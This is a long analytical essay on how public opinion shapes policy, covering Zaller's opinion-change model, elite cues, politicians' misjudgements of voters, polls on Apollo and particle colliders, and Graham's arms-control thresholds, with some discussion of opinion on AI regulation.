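The American political scientist John Zaller set out an influential model of who changes their mind after hearing from leaders in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A message changes someone's opinion only if the person receives it, which means coming across it and understanding it, and then accepts it:

chance of change = chance of receiving × chance of accepting once received.

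People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they also reject more of those that conflict with their values, because they know enough to notice the conflict and already have arguments of their own. People who pay little attention hear very little, but accept most of what they do hear. Three invented cases show how the chance of hearing a message combines with the chance of accepting it.

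| Attention to politics | Chance of receiving | Chance of accepting | Chance of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Low | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |

Moderately attentive people change their opinions most, because they hear enough to be influenced and know too little to resist. With these numbers, the chance of accepting a message falls linearly as the chance of receiving it, r, rises (0.875 − 0.75r). The chance of change is the product of the two, which peaks at just over 25% when r is 0.875 / 1.5, or about 0.58.

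Which people change their opinions depends on how much publicity a message gets. Suppose a story dominates the news for weeks, raising the chances of receiving it to 0.95 for highly attentive people, 0.8 for moderately attentive people and 0.5 for the least attentive, while their chances of accepting it stay the same. The chance of changing their opinion is then 0.19 for the highly attentive and 0.40 for the other two groups. A specialist dispute about missile defence might therefore change the opinions of moderately attentive people, whereas an accident that everyone hears about could have just as much effect on people who normally ignore politics.

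One weakness of the model is that researchers can rarely measure separately how many people receive a message and how many of those accept it. They see how many people changed their minds, but about a quarter would do so if 50% received the message and half of them accepted it, or if 90% received it and 28% of them accepted it. Zaller used people's political knowledge to estimate what they had received, but people who know more also differ in education, income and partisanship. Because different combinations can produce the same result, the model is easier to fit to past events than to use for predictions.

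### When leaders agree and when they divide

If leaders of both parties give the same message, even attentive people have little reason to reject it. If everyone who receives the message has a 0.8 chance of accepting it, the chance of a change in opinion is 0.72 for highly attentive people, 0.40 for the moderately attentive and 0.08 for the least attentive. Agreement among leaders therefore most affects the people who follow the news most closely, whatever their party.

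When party leaders are divided, attentive members of the two parties move apart instead of together, while inattentive ones stay roughly where they were. For example, if an attentive partisan hears nine messages in ten, and has a 0.8 chance of accepting one from their own side and a 0.2 chance of accepting one from the other, they have a 0.72 chance of moving towards their own leaders and a 0.18 chance of moving towards the opponents. For a partisan who hears only one message in ten, the figures are 0.08 and 0.02.

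Zaller found both patterns in American opinion on the Vietnam War. In 1964, when most leaders supported the war, attentive liberals and conservatives both supported it more than their less attentive counterparts did. By 1970 leaders had divided, and attentive liberals opposed the war much more than attentive conservatives did.

Opinion on AI partly fits the second pattern, because liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans have moved apart since 2023 while moderates' views have hardly changed. But ideology is only a rough measure of attention, and much of the change came before the arguments of autumn 2026. A better test would compare people who follow AI news closely with people who don't, within each party, before and after September.

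The model also implies that support for a programme may be most vulnerable when leaders start to argue about it. A proposal that both parties endorse may look very popular, especially among attentive people, because nobody they trust has told them to oppose it. Once scientists attacked the Safeguard missile defence system, it lost support first among highly educated Americans.

### When the public does not follow

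Some of the best evidence that people follow leaders comes from Trump's supporters. In an experiment in early 2017, the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope asked Americans about several policies and told some of them, at random, what Trump thought. Since he had taken both liberal and conservative positions on many issues, they could truthfully attribute either to him. Republicans moved towards whichever position they were told he held. Strong Republicans and people who knew little about politics moved most. *Follow the Leader?* (2012), by the political scientist Gabriel Lenz, found that voters often choose a politician first and adopt the politician's policies afterwards.

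Other experiments suggest that people think for themselves more than this. In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), John Bullock gave participants a description of a policy and the parties' positions on it. The policy's content affected their opinions at least as much as the parties' positions did. People may follow leaders mainly when they have no other information, and few polls about AI describe the policy in much detail.

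*A Bottom-Up Theory of Public Opinion about Foreign Policy* (2017), by Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff, reports five experiments in which the views of ordinary people influenced participants at least as much as those of political leaders. Kertzer and Zeitzoff argue that people lack information about foreign affairs but still have principles. Graham likewise found little support in the history of arms control for the idea that opinions simply spread downwards from elites. However, experiments of this kind present each message once and with equal prominence, while a president can repeat a message for months.

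Republican opinion in Georgia suggests limits to Trump's influence on his party's views of AI regulation. On 29 September he announced a voluntary accord under which companies would police themselves. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,000 likely Georgia voters on 7–15 October, found that 61% of Republicans still thought the government should do more to regulate AI instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves. Among Democrats, 82% thought so.

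The poll shows that a president can oppose stricter rules for months without winning over most of his party's voters in a competitive state. Trump may still have had an effect. Republican support for regulation might have been closer to 82% without him, and some voters may not have heard of the accord. He faced strong existing opinion, because most Americans already thought AI was developing too fast.

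The public's lack of confidence in either party on AI may further weaken politicians' influence. People can rely on a leader's position instead of studying an issue themselves only if they trust the leader on that issue, and voters can be loyal to a party without thinking it understands AI.

### What politicians think voters want

Even politicians who want to follow public opinion may be wrong about it. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (David Broockman and Christopher Skovron, 2018) used surveys of 3,765 American state legislative politicians from 2012 and 2014. The politicians estimated what share of their constituents supported each of several policies, drawn from a set of nine that included same-sex marriage and background checks for gun buyers.

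No pollster surveys every state legislative district, so Broockman and Skovron estimated district opinion from large national surveys. They worked out how opinion varied with traits such as age, race and education, then applied the results to each district's population. Politicians in both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than these estimates indicated. Republicans made much larger errors than Democrats, even when describing the same district. One likely reason is that Republican voters contacted politicians, especially Republican ones, more often than Democratic voters did.

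Congressional staff make similar mistakes. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes asked about a hundred senior aides to estimate opinion in their member's district or state on five issues, including the minimum wage and limits on carbon emissions. Most of their estimates were far off. Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups for information misjudged their constituents' opinions more, and aides tended to assume that constituents agreed with them. Only about a tenth of the aides approached took part, so the typical aide may do better or worse.

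These studies assume that the survey estimates are correct. Politicians might instead be estimating how people would vote after a hard-fought campaign, which can differ greatly from what they tell a pollster. In November 2016, 52% of voters in Maine rejected background checks for most private gun sales, a policy that usually gets more than 80% support in polls. A Maine legislator who guessed that half the voters wanted the checks would have been close to the election result, even though the guess was far below the polls. The nuclear freeze also did much worse on the ballot in California than in its best polls.

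Politicians' tendency to overestimate how conservative voters are does not seem to be unique to the United States. A later study of 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland found that most made the same error. However, Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira (2024), in *The People Think What I Think*, found that unelected American elites, including civil servants, lobbyists and journalists, misjudged the public in both directions, mostly by assuming that it shared their own views.

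If that error extends to AI, an official who favours a race with China may assume that the public does too, and a safety campaigner may assume that people who support regulation also support a ban. Nobody seems to have tested whether politicians know what their constituents think about AI. A researcher would first have to decide which poll to compare the politicians' guesses with, since polls can give very different figures for the same policy.

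### Whether elites reason differently

Many theories of opinion come from experiments on students or the general public, so they may not apply to experienced officials. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, Kertzer (2022) collected studies that ran the same experiment on elites and the public. He compared 162 pairs of results on how much changing the information people received altered their answers. In most pairs, the two groups reacted in the same direction and to a similar degree.

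He also examined twelve rounds of American foreign policy surveys, covering 43 years, in which elites and the public answered the same questions. The two groups often disagreed, but much of the gap disappeared once he adjusted for other differences between them, such as elites being more educated and more likely to be men. Expertise therefore explained less of the disagreement than political scientists had supposed.

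Elites and the public may still differ in ways these studies missed. Samples of elites are often small, so an experiment can easily miss a real difference. The studies also used "elite" for people as different as local councillors and senior diplomats. And an official answering a survey alone, with nothing at stake, may behave quite differently in a meeting with colleagues, with access to classified information and a minister waiting for advice.

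In Pew's survey of AI experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States. Four-fifths of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues were men, so part of the gap in optimism between researchers and the public probably reflects the gender balance of the field. Adjusting for gender can remove that part of the gap from a comparison, but a government that takes its advice from AI researchers will still hear mostly from men.

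## Support and cost in Apollo, the space station and particle colliders

Voters can approve of a programme and still not want to pay for it. Spaceflight and particle physics are clear examples because both cost billions and neither directly benefits most taxpayers. Apollo went ahead even though most polls found no majority willing to fund it. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider but kept the space station, and public opinion explains little of why it treated them differently.

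### The polls on Apollo

In May 1961, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a person on the Moon before the end of the decade. Launius (2003), in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, collected the polls that followed and rejected the common belief that Apollo was popular at the time. Throughout the 1960s, between 45 and 60% of Americans thought the government was spending too much on space. Other figures in the table come from The New Atlantis, an American journal, and from Gallup (1999).

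| Date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Should Americans "go all out" to beat the Russians to the Moon? | 26% yes, 66% not too important |
| 1965 | Should the country do everything possible, regardless of cost, to be first on the Moon? | 39% yes |
| Summer 1965 | Should the space budget change? | A third cut it, 16% raise it |
| October 1965 | Should the government fund human trips to the Moon? | More than half in favour |
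| 1967 | Is it important to reach the Moon before Russia? | 33% yes |
| July 1969 | Did the landing justify its expense? | 53% yes |
| April 1970 | Was the landing worth $4 billion a year for nine years? | 39% yes, 56% no |

The Moon landing still impressed Americans. Edwards-Levy, in *Would you go to the moon?*, reports that in the autumn of 1969, 49% named it the most outstanding event of the year anywhere in the world, about four times as many as named any other event. Many of them must have already thought it had cost too much, or come to think so within months.

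Support for Apollo was lowest when pollsters named another use for the money. In a 1965 Harris poll, between 51 and 58% of people preferred each alternative offered to spending $4 billion a year on the space programme. This poll was unusually favourable to Apollo, with more people supporting the programme than opposing it.

### Problems with the evidence

The polls on funding Moon trips varied a good deal in wording, though Launius presents them as answers to one question. The National Research Council's *Pathways to Exploration* (2014) gives the exact text of several. In May 1961 Gallup put the price at $40 billion, or about $225 per person. In 1967 Harris put it at $4 billion a year for the next few years, which came to about $20 per person per year. Both described roughly the same programme, but $225 sounds much larger than $20 a year. In 1970 Harris asked about $4 billion a year for nine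 years. The total of $36 billion was close to NASA's entire budget for that period, while Apollo itself cost about $25 billion.

Mentioning the cost in poll questions probably lowered support for Apollo. The New Atlantis reports that in 1961 about twice as many people backed the programme when the question left out the cost. But cost was not the only objection, because in a July 1967 Harris poll that did not mention money, more people opposed the programme than supported it.

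Launius's series of polls on funding Moon trips also has long gaps. It has none between June 1961 and February 1965, when NASA's budget grew fastest, or between July 1967 and April 1970, which includes the landing. He found that a majority favoured the trips "only" in October 1965, but he has just four polls from the 1960s.

Launius writes that about 80% of Americans have supported the existing level of space funding since 1965, but his other figures contradict this. If a third wanted a smaller budget that summer and 16% wanted a larger one, at most 51% wanted no change, or 67% including those who wanted more. In the eight polls that Gallup ran between 1984 and 1999, the share who wanted spending kept the same never exceeded 50%. Perhaps the 80% includes people who wanted only a small change, but Launius doesn't explain it.

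The polls are good evidence that Apollo never had a lasting majority willing to pay for it. They are weaker evidence that most Americans opposed it throughout the decade, because some of the majorities against it depended on the price stated in the question, and polls were too infrequent to track opinion from year to year.

### Why the government paid

Kennedy wanted to beat the Soviet Union, which had launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first person into orbit in April 1961. In a White House meeting he recorded in November 1962, he told James Webb, the head of NASA, that he was "not that interested in space" and that only the race with the Soviet Union could justify spending so much on it.

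The public seems to have felt the rivalry less strongly. In 1965 only 4% put reaching the Moon before Russia among their top three priorities for the government. The New Atlantis compared two Harris questions, one asking whether the programme was worth $4 billion a year and the other whether people would favour continuing it at the present rate if the Russians were not in space. Support was slightly higher on the first, so the journal concluded that the race had made only a marginal difference. This probably underestimates the effect of the race, because the first question got more support even though it named the price, which should have reduced support.

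Launius argues that Apollo needed political leaders to agree but the public only to acquiesce. Most opponents apparently did not care enough about space to punish a politician for funding it. At its height Apollo also employed about 400,000 people, most of them at companies and universities around the country, and NASA built or expanded centres in southern states whose members led important committees in Congress. A member could vote for Apollo to protect local jobs even if constituents were unenthusiastic about going to the Moon. The polls can't show how much these jobs mattered compared with the Cold War, since both gave Congress a reason to fund the programme.

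NASA's share of federal spending peaked at about 4.4% in 1966 and had fallen to about 2.3% by 1969, the year of the Moon landing. It fell partly because NASA had already paid for most of the rockets and test sites. The Vietnam War and anti-poverty programmes also competed for money, and *Newsweek* wrote that they made spaceflight seem like "an embarrassing national self-indulgence". Congress and President Lyndon Johnson protected funding for the landing but cut the projects NASA had planned to follow it.

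Public support for space spending fell along with NASA's budget, but by much less. The share of Americans who wanted to cut space spending rose from a third in 1965 to 40% about three and a half years later, while NASA's share of the budget almost halved. A change of about seven points is unlikely to have caused such large cuts by itself.

### How Apollo gained its reputation

Americans became steadily more likely to say that the space programme had been worth the money.

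| Date | What people judged | Pollster | Worth the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | The Moon landing, at $4 billion a year for nine years | Harris | 39% |
| 1979 | The space programme's benefits to the country | NBC/AP | 41% |
| 1994 | The space programme's benefits to the country | Gallup | 47% |
| 1999 | The space programme's benefits to the country | Gallup | 55% |
| 2019 | The space programme's benefits to the country | Gallup | 64% |
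| April 2026 | The benefits of NASA sending people into space | Ipsos | 62% |

The pollsters asked much the same question from 1979 to 2019, so the 23-point rise over those years is probably real. The questions in 1970 and 2026 were different, and comparing their results directly would exaggerate the change.

The most likely reason is that people remembered the achievement but not its cost. Americans in the 1960s were paying for a landing that might fail, whereas later generations knew it had succeeded and had paid nothing for it. Pollsters also stopped stating the cost. CBS News asked five times between 1979 and 2009 whether the landing had been worth the "time, effort and money", without giving a figure.

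Younger people learned about Apollo as history. In 1999 Gallup found that adults under 30, all born after the July 1969 landing, were the most likely to name Neil Armstrong as the first person on the Moon. Only 29% of those aged 65 and over could. Among all adults, correct answers rose from 39% in 1989 to 50% in 1999. No study followed the same people over these decades, so it is unclear how much of Apollo's better reputation came from people changing their minds and how much from new generations replacing old ones.

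Any new programme compared to Apollo still has to win support before the money is spent and while its success is uncertain, as Apollo did in 1961.

### Opinion at the launch of Artemis II

In April 2026 NASA launched Artemis II, its first crewed flight towards the Moon since 1972. Ipsos conducted the poll in the table just after the launch. Edwards-Levy reports that 34% disagreed that the benefits of sending people into space were worth the costs, that Republicans and Democrats gave nearly identical answers, and that 80% had a favourable view of NASA.

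The Ipsos result may depend on the question's vague reference to costs. In a 2003 CNN/USA Today/Gallup survey, support for a new programme to send astronauts to the Moon was 22 points lower when the question included the phrase "spending billions of dollars". An equal drop from 62% would leave 40%, almost the same as Harris found in 1970. The effect might be smaller today, but the Ipsos result doesn't show that 62% would approve a specific budget.

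A 2019 CBS poll shows the same gap between support for a flight and support for paying for it. Seventy-one per cent favoured sending astronauts back to the Moon, but only 45% thought giving NASA an extra $1.6 billion to do it by 2024 was a good use of money, and 52% thought the money would be better spent elsewhere. The $1.6 billion came to about $6 per adult.

Most people don't know what NASA costs. In 1997 Americans guessed on average that it received 20% of the federal budget, when it received under 1%. Polls about "current spending" are therefore hard to interpret, since someone who calls spending on space too high may be objecting to a sum many times larger than the real one. In the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, the share who thought the country spent too much on space fell from 59% in 1973 to 24% in 2021. NASA's share of the federal budget fell by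 more than half over the same period, so some people may have become satisfied because spending fell to the level they already thought right.

Space also remains a low priority. In a February 2021 Morning Consult survey, it came 25th of 26 priorities for the new Biden administration. Asked what the space programme should do, 63% of respondents called monitoring the climate an important or top priority, and 62% said the same about watching for asteroids that could hit the Earth. Only about a third said this about sending astronauts to the Moon or Mars. Protection from danger was more popular than exploration, although Morning Consult did not ask whether people would pay for either.

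### Two votes in June 1993

The Superconducting Super Collider was a particle accelerator under construction in Texas, in a tunnel that would have been 87 kilometres round. Space Station Freedom was a planned laboratory in orbit that later became the International Space Station. On 23 June 1993 the House of Representatives voted 216 to 215 against cancelling the station. The next day it voted 280 to 150 to stop funding the collider. The Senate wanted to keep funding the collider, but the House refused again in October, and Congress ended the project after spending about $2 billion.

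The station survived even though few Americans wanted to spend more on space. In September 1993 Gallup found that 41% wanted NASA's spending reduced and another 10% wanted it ended, the worst result in its series. Only 9% wanted an increase. Gallup had reminded people that taxes pay for all government spending, which probably made them less willing to support it, and it asked about NASA as a whole, not the station. Launius cites polls from 1995 to 1997 in which the public supported the station, but these came after the vote, and the polling firm Yankelovich ran them for Boeing, the station's main contractor. There seems to be no comparable series on the collider, so nobody can show that it was less popular than the station.

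Rising costs also do not explain the different outcomes, because the estimates for both projects had more than doubled. But the projects differed in several other ways that mattered to members of Congress.

| | Space station | Super Collider |
|---|---|---|
| Members for keeping it, June 1993 | 216 | 150 |
| Where the work was | NASA centres and contractors in many states | Largely in Texas |
| Foreign partners | Canada, Japan and European states had signed agreements | Little of the expected foreign money had arrived |
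| The White House | Ordered a cheaper design and lobbied hard | Supported it with less effort |

The collider once had wider political support. Some two dozen states hoped to host it, which gave their members of Congress a reason to back it until the government chose Texas in 1988. Physicists in other fields also warned that it would take money from their own research, but scientific criticism cannot explain much of the difference, since many scientists attacked the station too.

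The station survived by one vote, so almost any of its advantages could have saved it. It is more useful to ask why 66 more members supported the station than the collider, but two cases are too few to tell how much each advantage contributed. Later events suggest that foreign policy mattered. Russia joined the station project in late 1993, which gave the United States a way to keep Russian rocket engineers employed on peaceful work. In June 1994 the House voted to keep the station by 278 to 155. Opinion on NASA's budget had improved only slightly, with the share wanting it reduced or ended falling from 51% in September 1993 to 46% in December. According to the polls that Launius collected, Americans had liked the idea of working with Russia in space since the 1980s, so its popularity can't explain the sudden gain in votes.

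### What people say they would pay for a collider

CERN wants to build the Future Circular Collider in a circular tunnel 91 kilometres long. *Who Will Build the Next Giant Particle Collider?* in Scientific American reports that critics fear the plan could ruin the laboratory. The collider's first machine would start work in the late 2040s. The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) estimates the cost of this stage at about 20 billion Swiss francs in present value, including staff and operation.

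To find out whether taxpayers think particle colliders are worth the money, researchers have used contingent valuation, in which they describe a programme to people and ask what they would pay for it. For *Willingness to pay for basic research*, Catalano, Florio and Giffoni (2016) surveyed 1,022 university students in four countries. For *A contingent valuation experiment about future particle accelerators at CERN*, Florio and Giffoni (2020) used a representative sample of 1,005 French adults, whom a polling firm questioned in February 2018.

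The French respondents first read two pages about CERN and watched a two-minute film. They then chose between a future with new accelerators, for which they would pay higher taxes every year, and one without. The first sum varied at random between five versions of the questionnaire. In the version that started at €3, people who said yes were then asked about €5, and people who said no about €2. Finally, everyone stated the most they would pay. Florio and Giffoni asked about taxes rather than donations because taxes fund CERN and nobody can leave others to pay them. They also had respondents promise to answer honestly, since people tend to be more generous with imaginary money.

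Sixty-eight per cent of respondents agreed that CERN should do more research in the coming decades, but only about half would pay anything for new accelerators. The average sum they would pay depended heavily on how Florio and Giffoni calculated it. A standard model of the yes-or-no answers gave €3.97 a year, the average of the maximum sums people stated was €13.47, and a "spike" model, which allows for a large group who would pay nothing, gave €16.93. All three were above the roughly €2.70 that each adult in CERN's member states was already paying.

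An average can hide how little the typical person would pay. In the spike model, let s be the share who would pay nothing and b a number that measures how quickly acceptance falls as the price rises. Then

mean = ln(1/s) / b, and median = ln((1 − s)/s) / b.

In France s was 0.485, so ln(1/s) is about 0.724 and ln((1 − s)/s) about 0.060. A mean of €16.93 implies that b is about 0.043, which makes the median about €1.40. Most of these respondents would have voted against a yearly tax of €5, although their average willingness to pay was more than three times as high.

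### The nine-country survey

A later survey covered 10,448 people in nine countries, including both CERN members and non-members. Giffoni and colleagues (2026), in *Public Support and Ideological Resistance to Large-Scale Research Infrastructures*, report that 66% supported the new collider and 34% would pay nothing for it. The survey again asked about payment through taxes, according to *Identifying origins of anti-science sentiments for large-scale research projects* (2026), a summary by EPJ, which published the paper. "Support" therefore means being willing to pay at least something, a stricter test than approving of the research. More than 80% thought CERN's work advanced understanding of the universe and helped improve life, although only 41% had known of the laboratory and its mission.

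In the feasibility study, the median sum people were willing to pay each year was 2 francs in France, 20 in Switzerland, 24 in the United States and zero in Japan. The Japanese mean was 10 francs, so there too a minority who were willing to pay raised the average.

The study calculates from these answers that people in the member states value a future collider at 20 times its cost. At a cost of 20 billion francs, that is 400 billion, or about 35 francs a year from each of 380 million adults for 30 years. Yet the highest median in any member state surveyed was 20 francs. The calculation presumably uses means, which a few very high answers can raise substantially. Adding up everyone's valuation is a reasonable way to estimate a programme's total value, but it doesn't show that most people would accept a tax of that size.

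A more modest claim is better supported. Split equally, the 20 billion francs would come to less than 2 francs per adult per year. Actual payments would have to be somewhat higher, because the 20 billion is a discounted figure, but they would still be far below the Swiss median and fairly close to the French one. A CERN brochure (2026) makes a claim of this kind, that the public values the collider at more than its annual cost to member states. The feasibility study warns that such valuations depend on what people know about a project's costs and benefits, and excludes them from its main cost-benefit calculation.

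### Why a third would pay nothing

Giffoni and colleagues sorted the refusers into four groups by their reasons. The first said they could not afford to contribute, the second wanted the money spent on something other than research, and the third preferred research they considered more useful or urgent, such as medicine or climate science. Few people in these three groups were hostile to science. The fourth group, whom the researchers called "protest" respondents, distrusted government programmes or international organisations, or thought that only those who benefit from CERN should pay for it.

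EPJ puts the protest group at 18% but does not make clear whether this is a share of all respondents or only of those who refused. If it is a share of all respondents, protesters were slightly more than half of the refusers. If it is a share of refusers, they were only about 6% of the whole sample. In the French survey, only 29 of 1,005 people counted as protesters, but Florio and Giffoni used a narrower definition, limited to opposition to government-funded programmes and to international organisations.

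Protesters often had a good education, an above-average income and a strong interest in science, so teaching them more physics would probably not change their minds. Giffoni and colleagues attribute the refusals to mistrust of scientific institutions and of a perceived scientific elite, and describe the group's attitudes as anti-science. That label fits some of the reasons poorly, because a person can enjoy reading about particle physics but doubt that governments spend money well and think that physicists should find their own funding.

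How researchers treat protesters also affects how much support a programme seems to have. Florio and Giffoni excluded them when calculating average willingness to pay, reasoning that a protest does not show how much someone values the collider. Economists often do this, and excluding 29 people made little difference here. But a government that wants to raise a tax has to count these people, because they can vote against it whatever their reasons.

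## When public opinion changes a government's decision

Public opinion seems to have mattered more for nuclear arms control than for the space station and the Super Collider. Nuclear weapons frightened people, and pollsters asked about them for decades. Political scientists have used those polls, and larger collections of polls on all kinds of policy, to work out when governments do what the public wants.

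### Four arms control efforts

Graham collected more than 500 American surveys from 1938 to 1988 and compared them with the government's decisions in four efforts to limit nuclear weapons. He followed each effort through four stages: reaching the president's agenda, negotiating a text, ratification by the Senate, and carrying out the agreement.

| Effort | On the agenda | Negotiated | Ratified | Carried out |
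|---|---|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy | Yes | No | No | No |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anti-ballistic missile treaty and SALT I | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| SALT II | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |

The first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union ended in 1972. It produced limits on nuclear missiles and a treaty restricting anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming warheads.

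Because opinion and policy can match without one causing the other, Graham also checked whether the opinion came first and whether documents showed that officials knew of it and took it into account. He concluded that public opinion's influence depends largely on how many people agree.

| Share of the public | His name for it | Effect on the government |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | Plurality | Rarely influences a decision |
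| 50–59% | Majority | A popular president can defy it, but gives opponents an opening |
| 60–69% | Consensus | Influences policy even against powerful government agencies |
| 70–79% | Preponderance | Decides the policy and deters opponents from challenging it |
| 80% and over | Virtual unanimity | Sweeps all opposition away |

He put a consensus at roughly two-thirds because the Senate needs a two-thirds vote to ratify a treaty.

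### The Limited Test Ban Treaty

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test nuclear weapons only underground. Historians usually credit public fear of fallout, which grew after an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat in March 1954. Graham thinks this fear had much less influence. President Eisenhower confirmed his opposition to a test ban in June 1954, during the outcry. In later polls, only about 10 to 20% of people gave fallout as their reason for wanting to stop tests or supporting a treaty.

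Many more people wanted a test ban if the Soviet Union joined it. In surveys from 1955 and 1956, 15% thought the United States should stop its hydrogen bomb tests and 80% thought it should not. Interviewers asked the 80% about an agreement under which all countries, including Russia, would stop, and 62% of them, about half of the whole sample, called it a good idea. If the 15% who already wanted to stop also favoured an agreement, about 65% supported one.

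Graham finds examples of his four upper levels of public support in the decisions that followed. Eisenhower suspended tests in 1958 although a majority wanted to continue them, and critics used this against him and later against President Kennedy. But Eisenhower had a consensus behind him when he negotiated for a joint ban over the objections of his military and atomic energy advisers. Kennedy resumed testing after the Soviet Union did so in 1961, with 89% approval. In 1963, with polls showing support ranging from 60% to over 80%, the Senate ratified the treaty by 80 votes to 19, less than two months after it was signed.

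The Senate vote is probably his best example. Twenty-three senators had consistently opposed Kennedy on related issues, so about a dozen more votes against the treaty could have defeated it. He argues that polls released that summer persuaded doubtful senators that they had nothing to gain from a fight. But Kennedy had also made concessions. A private survey of senators had found that a ban on all tests would fall ten votes short, so Kennedy left underground tests out of the ban and promised military leaders more of them. These concessions alone may have won over some of the senators.

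Kennedy settled for the limited treaty before he knew how popular a joint ban was. Neither his pollster nor his national security staff had noticed that people who opposed a halt by the United States alone would support a joint one, so he could not use that support to strengthen his position in the negotiations. Several advisers believed that he later regretted not negotiating a complete ban.

### The anti-ballistic missile debate

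In 1969 President Nixon wanted to deploy the Safeguard missile defence system. The Senate split 50–50 on an amendment to stop it, and many members of Congress thought the public had turned against the system. But the polls Graham collected show that throughout the debate a plurality favoured building it, and only the highly educated turned against it that year. The polls also show a consensus for arms talks with the Soviet Union.

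About 70% of Americans had heard of the proposed system, but only about 40% had an opinion on it and no more than 8% knew any details. In 1964, only 6% knew that the country had no missile defence. Activists organised protests in about half a dozen cities, and heavy television coverage of the dispute made opposition look more widespread than it was.

In this case Graham concludes that government agencies, interest groups and elite opinion had most of the influence. This agrees with his scale, but partly because of how the scale is defined. If only 40% of people have an opinion, neither side can reach 50%, however lopsided opinion is. His lowest level can therefore describe either a divided public or an inattentive one, and a politician might treat the two quite differently.

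### Two worlds of opinion

Graham explains such misjudgements with a model of two worlds. In the first, the general public learns about events directly from the news, holds fairly stable views and pays little attention to arguments among specialists. The second consists of the opinion and policy elite, less than a tenth of the population, whose views shift more quickly with media coverage, government policy and intellectual fashion. Officials mostly hear from the elite and mistake its views for those of the public. Leaders connect the two worlds when they fit their words to what polls show people already think.

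In the 1956 presidential election, Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate, proposed a halt to large hydrogen bomb tests but did not make clear that the Soviet Union would have to stop as well. Eisenhower, who had access to confidential State Department polls, attacked the plan as one-sided. Stevenson's version of a test ban had 15% support. In the late 1970s, State Department officials promoted the SALT II treaty in specialist language. Specialists supported it, but support among the general public declined.

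The boundary between the two worlds is unclear. Graham's summary puts only the elite in the second world, but his chapter on the test ban also includes the attentive public, which he estimates elsewhere at 25 to 40% of Americans. The claim that officials misread the country is much more plausible if they listened to one person in ten than if they listened to nearly half the population.

The general public may also be less resistant to leaders than Graham suggests. Page, Shapiro and Dempsey, in *What Moves Public Opinion?*, found that network television news accounted for much of the change in Americans' policy preferences between surveys. News commentators and experts had strong positive effects. Popular presidents also tended to have positive effects, but unpopular presidents did not. Special interest groups tended to push opinion away from their own side. Graham cites the same research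 as evidence that presidents have little influence, since even popular ones moved opinion by only 5 to 10%. Both readings are fair, because experts can reach the public directly through television, without relying on attentive citizens to pass on their arguments.

### How far to trust the thresholds

Four cases are too few to establish five levels, especially when all four concern nuclear weapons and the same two powers. Graham also used these cases to work out the effect of each level, so they cannot independently test his conclusions. Nothing suggests that a government behaves differently at 70% than at 69%.

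Some of his own figures fit the scale poorly. Support for continued nuclear testing averaged 60% between 1946 and 1963, which he would call a consensus, yet the United States carried out no tests for 34 months of that period. The 89% approval for resuming them comes from a poll of Minnesota alone, which is weak evidence of near-unanimity across the country. The choice of question matters even more. In the surveys of 1955 and 1956, support for ending American tests was 15% or 65%, depending on whether the Soviet Union would stop too.

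According to Graham, influence also depends on whether activists know the polls and can use them. His cases make this plausible, but the thresholds are then hard to disprove, because when a large majority doesn't get its way, the failure can be blamed on its advocates for misunderstanding the public.

In early 2013, polls found that about 90% of Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers. President Obama and other advocates cited those polls constantly, so senators probably knew about them. A proposal to extend the checks got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed, despite virtually unanimous public support. Broader agreement probably makes a government more likely to act, but the levels of agreement should be read as a rough ranking, not as thresholds for political change.

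### Demand as a thermostat

Graham observes that the nuclear freeze movement grew when Reagan dropped strategic arms control and withered when he resumed negotiations. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), the American political scientist Christopher Wlezien offered a general model that fits this pattern. It can be written as

R = P* − P,

where R is the public's demand for more of a policy, P* is the level it would prefer and P is the present level. People want more when policy is below their preferred level and less when it is above it.

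Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures how strict the rules for a technology are. The public's preferred level is 60 and the present level is 50, so the difference, R, is 10. The government then tightens the rules to 65, and R becomes −5. People now want looser rules instead of stricter ones, although their preferred level is still 60.

Pollsters usually ask whether people want more or less of something, so they count the people on each side rather than measure R. Suppose three voters prefer strictness levels of 40, 60 and 80, and the government raises the level from 50 to 65. Before the change, two of the three want stricter rules. Afterwards, only one does. A pollster would report that support for stricter rules had fallen from 67% to 33%, and opponents might well call this a backlash, even though no voter's preferred level had changed.

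Demand for more action can also fade without the government going further than the public wants. Suppose the public wants policy at 60 and it starts at 50. If the government closes half of the gap each year, policy rises to 55 and then 57.5, while demand falls from 10 to 5 and then 2.5. A campaign may therefore lose supporters because the government is doing what it asked for.

American defence spending is a good example. In the General Social Survey, the share of respondents who thought the country spent too little on defence fell from more than half in 1980 to about three in ten in 1982, as a large military build-up began. This is better evidence than the rise and fall of the freeze movement because researchers can measure both public demand and spending.

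The model is less useful where policy is hard to measure, and safety rules are harder to compare than budgets. Researchers also rarely observe P* directly, so a fall in demand could mean either that policy has moved closer to what people want or that people now want less. The model works only if people notice that policy has changed. Events can also move the preferred level at the same time. If an accident raised P* from 60 to 80 while policy stood at 65, R would be 15, and demand would be higher than before the government acted.

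### Whose opinion does policy follow?

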